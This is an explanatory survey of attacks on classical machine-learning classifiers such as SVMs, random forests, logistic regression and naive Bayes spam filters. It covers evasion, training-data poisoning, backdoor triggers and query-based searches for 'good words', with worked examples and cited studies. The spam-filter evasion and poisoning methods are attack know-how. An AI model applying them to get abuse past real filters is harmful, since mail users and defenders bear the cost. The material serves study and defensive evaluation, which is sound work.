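# Attacks on support vector machines, random forests and other non-neural classifiers, at training time and at test time

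## The classifiers: logistic regression, support vector machines, trees and forests

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an attacker can make a program that learns from data go wrong, and what the program's owner can do about it. Most of the literature now concerns neural networks, the layered models behind image recognition and chatbots. But researchers broke spam filters, support vector machines and random forests before neural networks dominated the field, and these older models are still widely used. An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from or alter the inputs it classifies after training. How well either attack works depends a good deal on how the model learns and makes decisions.

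A binary classifier assigns each input to one of two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Each input is represented by numbers called features, such as how often the word "free" occurs in an email and how many links the email contains. The features of one input form a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and its class, or label, is $y = +1$ for one class and $y = -1$ for the other. A learning algorithm produces the classifier from a training set, which is a collection of inputs with known labels. Most of the classifiers below compute a score $f(x)$ and output $+1$ if the score is above a threshold (commonly zero) and $-1$ otherwise. If $+1$ means spam, raising the threshold lets more spam through but blocks fewer legitimate messages.

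Developers evaluate a trained classifier on a test set. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives the usual definitions. The test set comes from the same distribution as the training set but shares no examples with it, and accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the classifier gets right. Accuracy therefore predicts performance only on inputs that resemble the test set.

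### Logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the simplest score there is, a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b.$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Suppose a toy spam filter counts two words, with a weight of 0.8 for "free", a weight of −1.1 for "meeting" and an offset of −0.5. An email with three occurrences of "free" and one of "meeting" scores 2.4 − 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.8, which is above zero, so the filter marks it as spam. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. With two features it is a straight line, and with more it is the higher-dimensional equivalent, a hyperplane.

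The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts the score $s$ into a probability. Here the score is 0.8, so the estimated probability of spam is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$.

Training needs a measure of how badly a given choice of weights does, and this is the loss. For one example with label $y$ the logistic loss is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right).$$

The product $y f(x)$, the signed score, is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. If the email above is spam, its loss is 0.37; if it is legitimate, the loss is 1.17. The algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to lower the total loss over the training set. Each example contributes to each adjustment in proportion to $\sigma(-y f(x))$. This factor is 0.88 for an example on the wrong side with a signed score of −2, and 0.05 for one on the right side with a signed score of 3. It never reaches zero,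 so every training example keeps some influence on the boundary.

When a hyperplane can separate the two classes perfectly, doubling all the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty such as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the total loss, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector and $\lambda$ sets how strongly large weights are penalized. The penalized problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

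### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) can use the same linear score but chooses the boundary differently. When many hyperplanes separate the training data, *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) starts from the one with the largest margin, the widest empty strip between the two classes. By convention, the weights are scaled so that the examples nearest the boundary have a signed score of exactly 1. The strip is then $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide, so maximizing its width means minimizing $\lVert w \rVert^2$ while every example keeps a signed score of at least 1.

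Suppose a support vector machine classifies emails by one feature, the number of links. Two legitimate emails contain 1 and 2 links, and two spam emails contain 4 and 9. The boundary goes at 3, midway between the closest emails of the two classes, with $w = 1$ and $b = -3$. If the spam email with 9 links had 90 instead, the boundary would not move, because it depends only on the emails with 2 and 4 links, which are called the support vectors.

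Real data seldom separate so neatly. One might then look for the hyperplane that makes the fewest training errors, but as Cortes and Vapnik point out, that problem is in general NP-complete: nobody knows a method that solves it efficiently in every case. They minimize the total amount by which examples fall short of their required score, which is tractable. In the form that is now standard, training minimizes

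$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\right).$$

The first part is the same penalty on large weights as before, and the second is the hinge loss. The constant $C$ controls how much the hinge loss counts relative to the penalty. A large $C$ puts more emphasis on fitting every example, while a small $C$ allows more misfits in exchange for a wider margin.

| Signed score | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
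|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are the reason why only some training points fix an SVM's boundary. An example with a signed score above 1 contributes no loss, and a small move of the boundary would not change that, so it exerts no pull at all. The solution has the form

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i,$$

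where the optimality conditions of the training problem allow $\alpha_i$ to be positive only for examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. Anyone could delete all the other examples, train again and get the same classifier. For data that a hyperplane separates without error, Cortes and Vapnik cite a bound that makes this a virtue: the expected probability of a mistake on a new example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. On real problems they found that ratio to be as low as 0.03.

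A flat boundary is too crude for many tasks. Computing new features from the original ones, such as squares and products, helps because a hyperplane in the larger space corresponds to a curved boundary in the original space. Computing all the new features quickly becomes impractical, though. Cortes and Vapnik note that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 over 200 features may call for a hyperplane in a billion dimensions. However, the SVM needs only the dot products between pairs of examples in the larger space, and a kernel is a function $K(u,v)$ that computes this dot product directly from the original features. For $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 1)$, the kernel $K(u,v) = (u \cdot v)^2$ gives $(3 + 2)^2 = 25$. Mapping each vector to $(x_1^2, \sqrt{2}\,x_1x_2, x_2^2)$ and then taking the dot product gives the same result, $9 + 12 + 4 = 25$.

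With a kernel the score becomes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b,$$

so the classifier compares each new input with its support vectors. A popular choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $K(u,v) = e^{-\gamma \lVert u - v \rVert^2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart; $\gamma$ sets how quickly. The score is then a weighted vote of the support vectors in which near ones count for more. Unlike logistic regression, an SVM yields no probability of its own. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, warns in *Support Vector Machines* that getting one takes an expensive extra round of five-fold cross-validation.

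### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives an example that an algorithm learned from simulated data on credit applications:

```
Does the applicant already have a loan with the bank?
├─ yes → refuse
└─ no  → Is the balance at least 10,354.5?
         ├─ no  → refuse
         └─ yes → Is the applicant older than 26.5?
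                  ├─ no  → refuse
                  └─ yes → approve
```

A 30-year-old applicant with no loan and a balance of 12,000 follows the "no" branch, then "yes", then "yes", and gets the credit. The end points, which hold the answers, are called leaves. Because each question compares a single feature with a threshold, the tree divides the input space into rectangular regions and gives every input in a region the same answer.

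The standard algorithm for learning a tree is greedy. As Calzavara and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts with the whole training set in one leaf and tries candidate splits, each defined by a feature and a threshold. It keeps the split that leaves the labels on each side least mixed, commonly measured by information gain, then repeats this on each side separately. It stops when no split helps or the tree reaches its maximum depth, and each leaf takes the majority label of the training examples in it. The best first split may not lead to the best tree, but finding the best tree is NP-hard, and Marton notes that greedy methods remain the most common approach.

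### Forests and boosted trees

Splits low in a tree are based on few training examples, and a single tree is often a mediocre classifier. A tree ensemble combines many trees.

Breiman (2001) introduced the random forest, which grows its trees independently and gives each one vote. To make the trees differ, the algorithm trains each on its own sample, drawn at random with replacement from the training set. Each sample leaves out about a third of the examples. At each node, the algorithm also considers only a small random group of features. In Breiman's tests on sonar signals, the individual trees were wrong 31.7% of the time on average, and the forest 15.9%. On images of letters, the error rates were 19.8% and 3.5%.

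The gain depends on the trees making different mistakes. Breiman proved that a forest's error is at most

$$\frac{\bar\rho\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2},$$

where the strength $s$ is the average share of votes for the right class minus the share for the wrong one (in the case of two classes), and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees. If the trees are right 80% of the time, $s$ is 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 then gives a useless bound of 89%, while a correlation of 0.1 brings it down to 18%. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose. It still shows why the algorithm goes to such lengths to keep its trees apart.

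Boosting builds trees in sequence, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. For example, if the target is the number 10 and the first tree predicts 7, the second is trained to predict the remaining 3. If the second predicts 2, the third is trained to predict the remaining 1. The final prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) generalized this into gradient boosting, which works with a range of losses, including a logistic loss for classification. The leaves of boosted trees hold numbers instead of labels. If an input lands in leaves worth 0.9, −0.4 and −0.2, its score is 0.3 and the ensemble predicts $+1$. A random forest fits the same scheme if each leaf holds $+1$ or $-1$, so *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) treats both kinds of ensemble as a sum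 of leaf values with a threshold at zero.

Boosted trees still perform about as well as any other model on tabular data, such as the records kept by hospitals, banks and manufacturers. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared model families without tuning on 1,815 small and medium-sized datasets. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of them, neural networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a large model pretrained on synthetic tables, on 34.5%. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, attributes the continued use of logistic regression, SVMs and random forests to their efficiency, interpretability and low computing requirements.

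### Which models have a gradient

The gradient of a score is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a linear score the gradient is simply $w$, the same everywhere: in the toy spam filter one more "free" always adds 0.8. For an SVM with an RBF kernel it varies from place to place, but a short formula gives it:

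$$\nabla f(x) = 2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, K(x_i, x)\,(x_i - x).$$

Each support vector raises or lowers the score as $x$ moves toward it. The gradient is close to zero when $x$ is far from all the support vectors, but elsewhere it is a good guide to how an attacker should change $x$.

A tree offers no such guide. Change the balance of the successful applicant from 12,000 to 11,000 and the answer stays exactly the same. Change it to 10,354 and the answer flips. The output is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero inside every box and undefined at the edges, and nothing in the output at 12,000 hints that a threshold lies nearby. Adding up hundreds of trees gives more and smaller boxes, but the sum is still made of flat steps. (The "gradient" in gradient boosting is that of the loss with respect to the ensemble's score, which does exist. It is no help with the features.)

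The classifiers differ in the same way during training. A small change to one training example shifts the weights of a regularized logistic regression by a small amount that calculus can predict, while a greedy tree either keeps its split or switches to a different one. Marton's thesis attempts to train trees by gradient descent anyway. The tree still uses hard yes-or-no questions when it predicts, but the training procedure substitutes a workable gradient for the missing one.

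### Distances between inputs

Researchers use four distances to measure how much one input $x$ differs from another, $x'$. The table below lists Kantchelian and colleagues' definitions, and the last column shows each distance for $x = (2, 5, 1, 0)$ and $x' = (2, 8, 1, 4)$, whose coordinates differ by 0, 3, 0 and 4.

| Distance | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | number of features that differ | 2 |
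| $L_1$ | sum of the absolute differences | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| $L_2$ | square root of the sum of the squared differences | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| $L_\infty$ | largest single difference | 4 |

The choice of distance matters because each one treats a different sort of change as small. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 by all four measures. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of only 0.1 in $L_\infty$, but of 2.8 in $L_2$, 78.4 in $L_1$ and 784 in $L_0$. When features can only be 0 or 1, as when they record whether a word is present, $L_1$ equals $L_0$, and $L_\infty$ is 1 for any change, so it cannot distinguish small changes from large ones.

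Distance also depends on the units of each feature. In the credit example, a difference of 1,000 in the balance would outweigh any difference in age, so people usually rescale features to a common range before measuring distance. Even then, the distance doesn't reflect that some features are much harder to change in practice than others. Kantchelian and colleagues account for this with a version of $L_0$ that gives each feature its own weight.

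## Attacks at training time and attacks at test time

A test-time attack, or evasion, alters an input so that it is misclassified, without changing the trained classifier. A training-time attack, or poisoning, adds or changes training data so that the learning algorithm produces a faulty classifier. A spammer could use either to get an email past a filter, but the two attacks involve different mathematical problems.

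### Evasion: finding a small change that works

Suppose a classifier with score $f$ handles an input $x$ correctly. The attacker looks for the closest input $x'$ that falls in the other class:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign} f(x') \neq \operatorname{sign} f(x),$$

where $d$ is a distance such as $L_1$ or $L_2$. Researchers call an altered input that succeeds an adversarial example. In the toy spam filter, the email with three occurrences of "free" and one of "meeting" scored 0.8. A second "meeting" lowers the score to −0.3 and the email gets through, at an $L_1$ distance of 1.

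The attacker can also fix the largest allowed change in advance, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and look for the lowest score within it (taking $+1$ to mean malicious):

$$\min_{x'} \; f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

Minimizing the classifier's score suits a spammer better than minimizing the change to the email. An email that barely crosses the boundary may be caught if the owner adjusts the filter slightly, while one with a very low score can still get through. Both methods were in use by 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One group minimized the change when attacking neural networks, and another minimized the score when attacking linear classifiers, SVMs with kernels and small neural networks.

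### Poisoning: a problem with two levels

A poisoner chooses a set of training points $P$ to add to the clean training set $T$, and the learner then trains on both. The attacker wants the result to do badly on a validation set $V$, a collection of correctly labelled examples that serves to measure the damage:

$$\max_{P} \; L\big(V, \hat f_P\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat f_P = \arg\min_{f} \; L\big(T \cup P, f\big).$$

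$L(V, f)$ is the total loss of classifier $f$ on the examples in $V$, and any regularization penalty belongs in the learner's problem on the right. The definition also needs a limit on the size of $P$, usually stated as a poisoning fraction, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. An attacker who cares about only one email can set $V$ to just that email.

Poisoning is harder to compute than evasion because the learner's minimization is nested inside the attacker's maximization. To evaluate a candidate $P$, the attacker must determine which classifier the learner would produce from it. In principle, this requires retraining for every candidate.

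### Both attacks on one small classifier

Suppose a classifier with a single feature is trained on the benign values 1, 2 and 3 and the malicious values 7, 8 and 9. The learner computes the mean of each class, 2 and 8, and sets the threshold at their midpoint, 5. The classifier flags any value above 5 as malicious.

An attacker wants to get an input with the value 7 past the classifier. At test time, the attacker can only do this by lowering the value to just under 5, a change of a little more than 2. If the feature is the number of links in a spam email, the spammer has to remove some links.

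At training time the attacker can leave the 7 unchanged and add one training example with the value 20 and the label "benign". The benign mean rises to 26/4 = 6.5, the threshold moves to 7.25, and the 7 is classified as benign. The learner's part of the two-level problem is easy here because the mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the examples of its class. Adding a benign value $p$ gives a threshold of $4 + (6 + p)/8$, so any $p$ above 18 raises the threshold above 7.

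The table shows what happens under some other kinds of poisoning.

| Change to the training data | Benign mean | Malicious mean | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 5 | all six values correct |
| Add 20 as benign | 6.5 | 8 | 7.25 | 7 passes |
| Add 9 as benign, five times | 6.38 | 8 | 7.19 | 7 passes |
| Relabel 7 as benign | 3.25 | 8.5 | 5.88 | 7 is still flagged |
| Relabel 7 and 8 as benign | 4.2 | 9 | 6.6 | 7 is still flagged |
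| Add 0 as malicious, four times | 2 | 3.43 | 2.71 | the benign 3 is flagged |

A check that rejects training values above 9 would stop the single 20, but five 9s would still work, so the attacker would need five examples instead of one. Such a check is a form of data sanitization, which means removing or relabelling suspicious examples before training. A label flip changes an example's label but not its features. Flipping two of the three malicious examples is not enough here, which is consistent with Vassilev and colleagues' remark that label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to degrade a classifier generally. The attack in the last row has the opposite aim, to make the classifier block something harmless.

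### The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks along three axes in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. The first axis is influence. Causative attacks alter the training process through the training data, while exploratory attacks do not. The second is the type of security violation. Integrity attacks get malicious inputs accepted (false negatives), while availability attacks make the system unusable. The third is specificity, which ranges from attacks on a particular input (targeted) to attacks on a broad class of inputs (indiscriminate).

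Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, extended the scheme and illustrated all eight combinations with attacks on a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | train the filter to pass one particular spam | train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | train it to pass any of several spams | train it to block normal email broadly |
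| Exploratory, targeted | disguise one chosen spam | flood one particular inbox |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | disguise any spam | flood any of several inboxes |

In their example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words are present cannot tell the two apart. If it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it learns to pass the spam. This training must happen before the spam campaign starts, and words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra", are harder to make the filter accept.

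In a causative availability attack, the attacker mixes ordinary words into obvious spam, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. The attacks on the filter SpamBayes worked this way. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant using such an attack to block a competitor's sales traffic.

In the 2006 version, "exploratory" covers evasion and also probing a classifier, or analysing it offline, to discover information about it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) accordingly added privacy as another kind of violation, for attacks that extract confidential information from the learner.

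The meaning of "availability" also shifted. In 2006 it meant so many false positives and false negatives that the system became useless. In the 2010 version it refers mainly to false positives, which are harmless inputs that the classifier blocks. In work on poisoning, "availability attack" now usually means an attack that raises the classifier's errors generally, and "integrity attack" means one that gets particular inputs misclassified while overall accuracy stays normal.

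### Measuring security with an explicit attacker

A designer can use a taxonomy to identify possible attacks, but not to estimate how badly they would affect a given classifier. Ordinary testing doesn't measure this either, because it assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) proposed that designers simulate attacks before deploying a classifier and specify three things about the attacker each time.

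The attacker's goal combines a security violation with a degree of specificity, and the designer expresses it as a quantity for the attacker to maximize or minimize. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and type of classifier, the trained parameters, and any feedback the attacker can get by submitting inputs. Capability covers whether the attacker can alter training data, test data or both, whether the attack changes the proportions of the classes, how many examples of each class the attacker controls, and which features can change and by how much. The limits on feature changes can reflect practical constraints, such as the need for a malicious program to still work after the attacker alters it. From the goal, knowledge and capability, the designer can work out the attacker's best strategy and measure the classifier's performance under it.

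Biggio and colleagues applied the method to a choice between two linear spam filters, an SVM and a logistic regression. They took 20,000 emails from a public collection in chronological order, trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the rest. Each feature recorded whether a word was present (1) or absent (0), and they tried vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, which made eight filters in all. Their spammer knew every weight and could insert or disguise up to $n_{\max}$ words in each spam email:

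$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_i w_i x'_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \le n_{\max}.$$

This is an evasion problem with a budget. To solve it for a linear filter with such features, the spammer goes through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, inserts missing words with negative weights, disguises present words with positive weights, and stops after $n_{\max}$ changes.

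They then plotted performance against $n_{\max}$. Their measure was the share of spam caught, averaged in effect over all thresholds at which the filter wrongly blocks at most 10% of legitimate mail. With no attack, the eight filters performed very similarly. Under attack, they declined at very different rates, and all reached zero between 30 and 50 changed words. The logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every strength of attack, though a designer who looked only at performance without an attack would have had no reason to choose it.

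The spammer represented by the curves is unusually well informed, edits the feature vectors directly, and doesn't have to write a readable email. But an attacker doesn't always need such knowledge. Biggio and colleagues also simulated impostors attacking a system that identifies people by face and fingerprint together. The impostors knew whom they were impersonating and which traits the system used, but nothing about its decision rule. At a setting where the system normally accepted 0.1% of impostors, a perfect copy of the face raised the figure to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint raised it to about 70%. Real copies would be imperfect, so the true figures may be lower.

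The same kind of plot works for poisoning, with the poisoning fraction on the horizontal axis. Biggio and colleagues suggest stopping at 50%, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the training data.

### What NIST keeps and renames

The NIST guide keeps the distinction between goals, knowledge and capabilities. It renames integrity, availability and privacy as integrity violation, availability breakdown and privacy compromise. It also replaces "causative" with "training-time" and "exploratory" with "deployment-time", which covers evasion and attacks on privacy.

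Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows, using three terms that were already common. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers the classifier gives. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the features and have similar data but not know the trained parameters. Such an attacker can train a substitute classifier, called a surrogate, and develop an attack against it that may transfer to the real classifier.

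The guide lists six attacker capabilities. Five are control of the training data, the test data, the model's parameters and the learning algorithm's source code, and the ability to submit queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. Someone who uploads a malicious file to a threat-intelligence service is usually in this position, because antivirus software or another outside process supplies the label. Researchers call poisoning under this restriction clean-label poisoning.

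The NIST scheme also classifies some attacks differently. Barreno and colleagues treated specificity and the type of violation as independent, so training a filter to block one competitor's message was a targeted availability attack. In the NIST scheme, availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, and targeted poisoning counts as an integrity violation. The attack on the competitor is therefore an integrity violation, even though it still stops someone from receiving an email. The older scheme describes such cases better. NIST lists corrections to the guide by Vassilev and colleagues, but no newer edition.

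### Backdoors need an act at both times

A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes a classifier err only on inputs containing a trigger chosen by the attacker. Suppose a spammer gets emails containing a made-up word into the toy filter's training set, all labelled legitimate, and there are enough of them that the filter gives the word a weight of −3. Ordinary emails don't contain the word, so the filter works as before on a clean test set. If the spammer later adds the word to a spam email that would have scored 0.8, the score drops to −2.2 and the email gets through.

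The poison has no effect until somebody presents the trigger, which is just a meaningless word before the poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They add that the trigger must be rare in normal use for the attack to succeed, because otherwise the errors would reveal it. Researchers have planted backdoors in malware classifiers built from random forests, boosted trees and SVMs, as well as in neural networks.

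### Two meanings of "test-time poisoning"

People sometimes use "poisoning" loosely for any doctored input, in which case "test-time poisoning" means evasion. Huang and colleagues come close to this usage when they write that an adversary can "poison the learner's classifications". Their first example is a spam message made to look legitimate, which does not change the learner.

Test-time poisoning, in the strict sense, corrupts a model that keeps learning from the inputs it receives in use. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) describes such attacks on four methods that update a neural network at test time. The attackers built adversarial examples on surrogate models and submitted them to the target, which substantially reduced its performance. The model eventually recovered, but the researchers considered the temporary damage enough to cause a safety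 incident. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier studies might have overstated the danger by giving the attacker too much knowledge and access. When they compared attacks under more realistic assumptions, they found the adaptation methods more robust than researchers had believed.

Evasion causes an error on the altered input, while test-time poisoning in the strict sense causes errors on other people's unaltered inputs.

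Spam filters and intrusion detectors have the same problem even without a special adaptation method, because their owners often retrain them on recent data. Suppose the small classifier with its threshold at 5 retrains after every input, using its own prediction as the label. The attacker submits a value just under 5, which is classified as benign, added to the benign training examples and raises the threshold to about 5.4. The next value, just under 5.4, raises it to about 5.6. After 27 such inputs the threshold is above 7, and the original malicious value is classified as benign without being altered. Each submission is a test-time input when it arrives and training data afterwards. The attack would fail if a person checked the labels.

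Huang and colleagues describe a similar attack on a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in network traffic and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. The attacker sends extra traffic along one route, adding more each week, so that the detector learns to treat large volumes there as normal. The detector missed significantly more of the later attacks within a few weeks when the traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week. Weekly increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have this effect but were harder to notice.

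The attacker can also avoid doing any harm while the detector collects its training data. Biggio and colleagues consider a detector that represents each network packet by how often each byte value occurs in it. An attacker can shuffle the bytes of a malicious packet so that it no longer performs an intrusion. The shuffled packet has the same byte counts as the original, so a detector trained on it learns to accept the original too.

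Attacks through retraining have happened outside the laboratory. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted many near-identical samples of a ransomware family to the malware-analysis service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. In both cases the attackers prepared their data after the classifier was in use and relied on its continuous updates.

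### What the attacks demand and how far the damage spreads

Evasion requires the least access, because spammers and malware authors already control the input they need to alter. Knowledge of the classifier helps, but real attackers often succeed without mathematical methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

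To poison a model, an attacker must be able to tamper with the training data at the right time and with labels that help the attack. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice for this reason. Retraining on data from users makes it much easier. A backdoor requires the most access, because the attacker must also be able to put the trigger into later inputs.

Evasion affects one input at a time, without changing the classifier. Poisoning changes how the classifier treats everyone's inputs, so once the threshold in the small example has moved to 7.25, any value between 5 and 7.25 passes, whoever sends it. A backdoor falls between the two because it causes errors only on inputs with the trigger, but anyone who learns the trigger can use it.

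An exception for evasion arises when many organizations run the same classifier. An attacker who gets one copy can test an input on it privately and then use that input against all of them, as Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006. Training a separate classifier for each organization would prevent this, but each classifier would have less training data.

How easily an owner can notice an attack also depends on its type. Availability poisoning usually shows up in standard measures of performance because it causes so many errors. Targeted poisoning and backdoors leave those measures almost unchanged. If the owner discovers poisoned examples, deleting them and retraining removes their effect. Discovering an adversarial example is less useful, since the decision boundary it exploited is unchanged.

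## Spam filters attacked at both times

Most statistical spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words in a message as independent of one another once the class is known. The log odds of spam are then a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}.$$

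In a naive Bayes filter, a word that occurs in 2% of legitimate messages and 0.2% of spam adds ln 0.1, or about −2.3, to a message's spam score. Because the filter sums these weights, it is a linear classifier like logistic regression, except that its weights come from counting how many messages of each kind contain each word. Spammers can get past it by adding words with negative weights, if they can find out which words those are.

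### Random words and personal words

Paul Graham, a programmer and early advocate of Bayesian spam filters, argued in 2002 that spammers couldn't find out which words a particular user's filter treats as legitimate. The words that count most strongly are the names of the user's friends and terms the user needs at work, which differ from one recipient to the next. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he tried in 2004 on a filter called POPFile. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

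In the second he also put a web bug in each message, a remote image that alerts the sender when the mail program loads it. Whenever a message got through, he used its added words to train a second Bayesian classifier. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that worked, including "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion of the attack, guessed that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. That would make these words the sort of personal vocabulary Graham had in mind. Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and a mail program that blocks remote images removes the feedback it needs.

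### A game between filter and spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which the spammer and the filter know everything about each other. Each change to a message reduces the spammer's utility, and getting the message through adds a fixed amount. For each spam message that the filter would block, the spammer finds the set of changes that gets it through with the smallest loss of utility, and makes them if the loss is less than the gain. If every added word reduces utility equally, the spammer first adds the words that most strongly suggest legitimate mail. If longer words reduce it more, the problem becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but rounding the weights to whole numbers makes it manageable.

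The filter then replies to this strategy. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. The probability that a spammer sends $x'$ is

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}),$$

and the new filter uses this in place of $P(x' \mid \text{spam})$. A message that only just passes the old filter becomes suspicious if many spam messages would have turned into it.

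Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They assumed that the spammer would change up to 20 words to get a message through, and they counted blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
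| None | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Naive Bayes also blocked two legitimate messages in every case, while the new filter blocked at most one. The new filter does better because it assigns zero probability under the spam class to any message that naive Bayes would block and a spammer could easily disguise, since a rational spammer would have disguised it. Some legitimate messages get through as a result, but so would such a message from a spammer who hadn't disguised it.

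The new filter thus depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for many rounds, allowing the spammer only to add words, and it never settled. When the spammer used certain words heavily in one round, the filter began to treat them as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam, and the spammer used them again.

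### Good words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that real attackers don't have complete knowledge of the filter, and measured how well attacks work without it. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, using almost 290,000 features, mostly words. They set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then estimated how many words an attacker would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through.

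| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | never works | never works |
| Words frequent in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Words much more frequent in English than in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Test messages, any good words | 59 | 20 |
| Test messages, best words only | 29 | 9 |

The second and third rows give the result for the best of four collections of English text. Random words make a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. Choosing words by comparing public text with an archive of spam works much better and needs no access to the filter. This weakens Graham's argument, although Lowd and Meek used the same filters for all users, and a personal filter would be harder to guess.

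The last two rows are for a spammer who can send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The spammer starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word, so both are normally close to the decision boundary. The spammer then adds each dictionary word separately to the blocked version. Any word that gets it through has a negative weight.

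To find the strongest good words, the spammer adds a good word and a spammy word to a message. If the message passes, the good word outweighs the spammy one. Repeating the comparison with different spammy words sorts the good words by strength. This took about 62,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 69,000 against logistic regression, compared with about 3,100 and 4,300 for the simpler method. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

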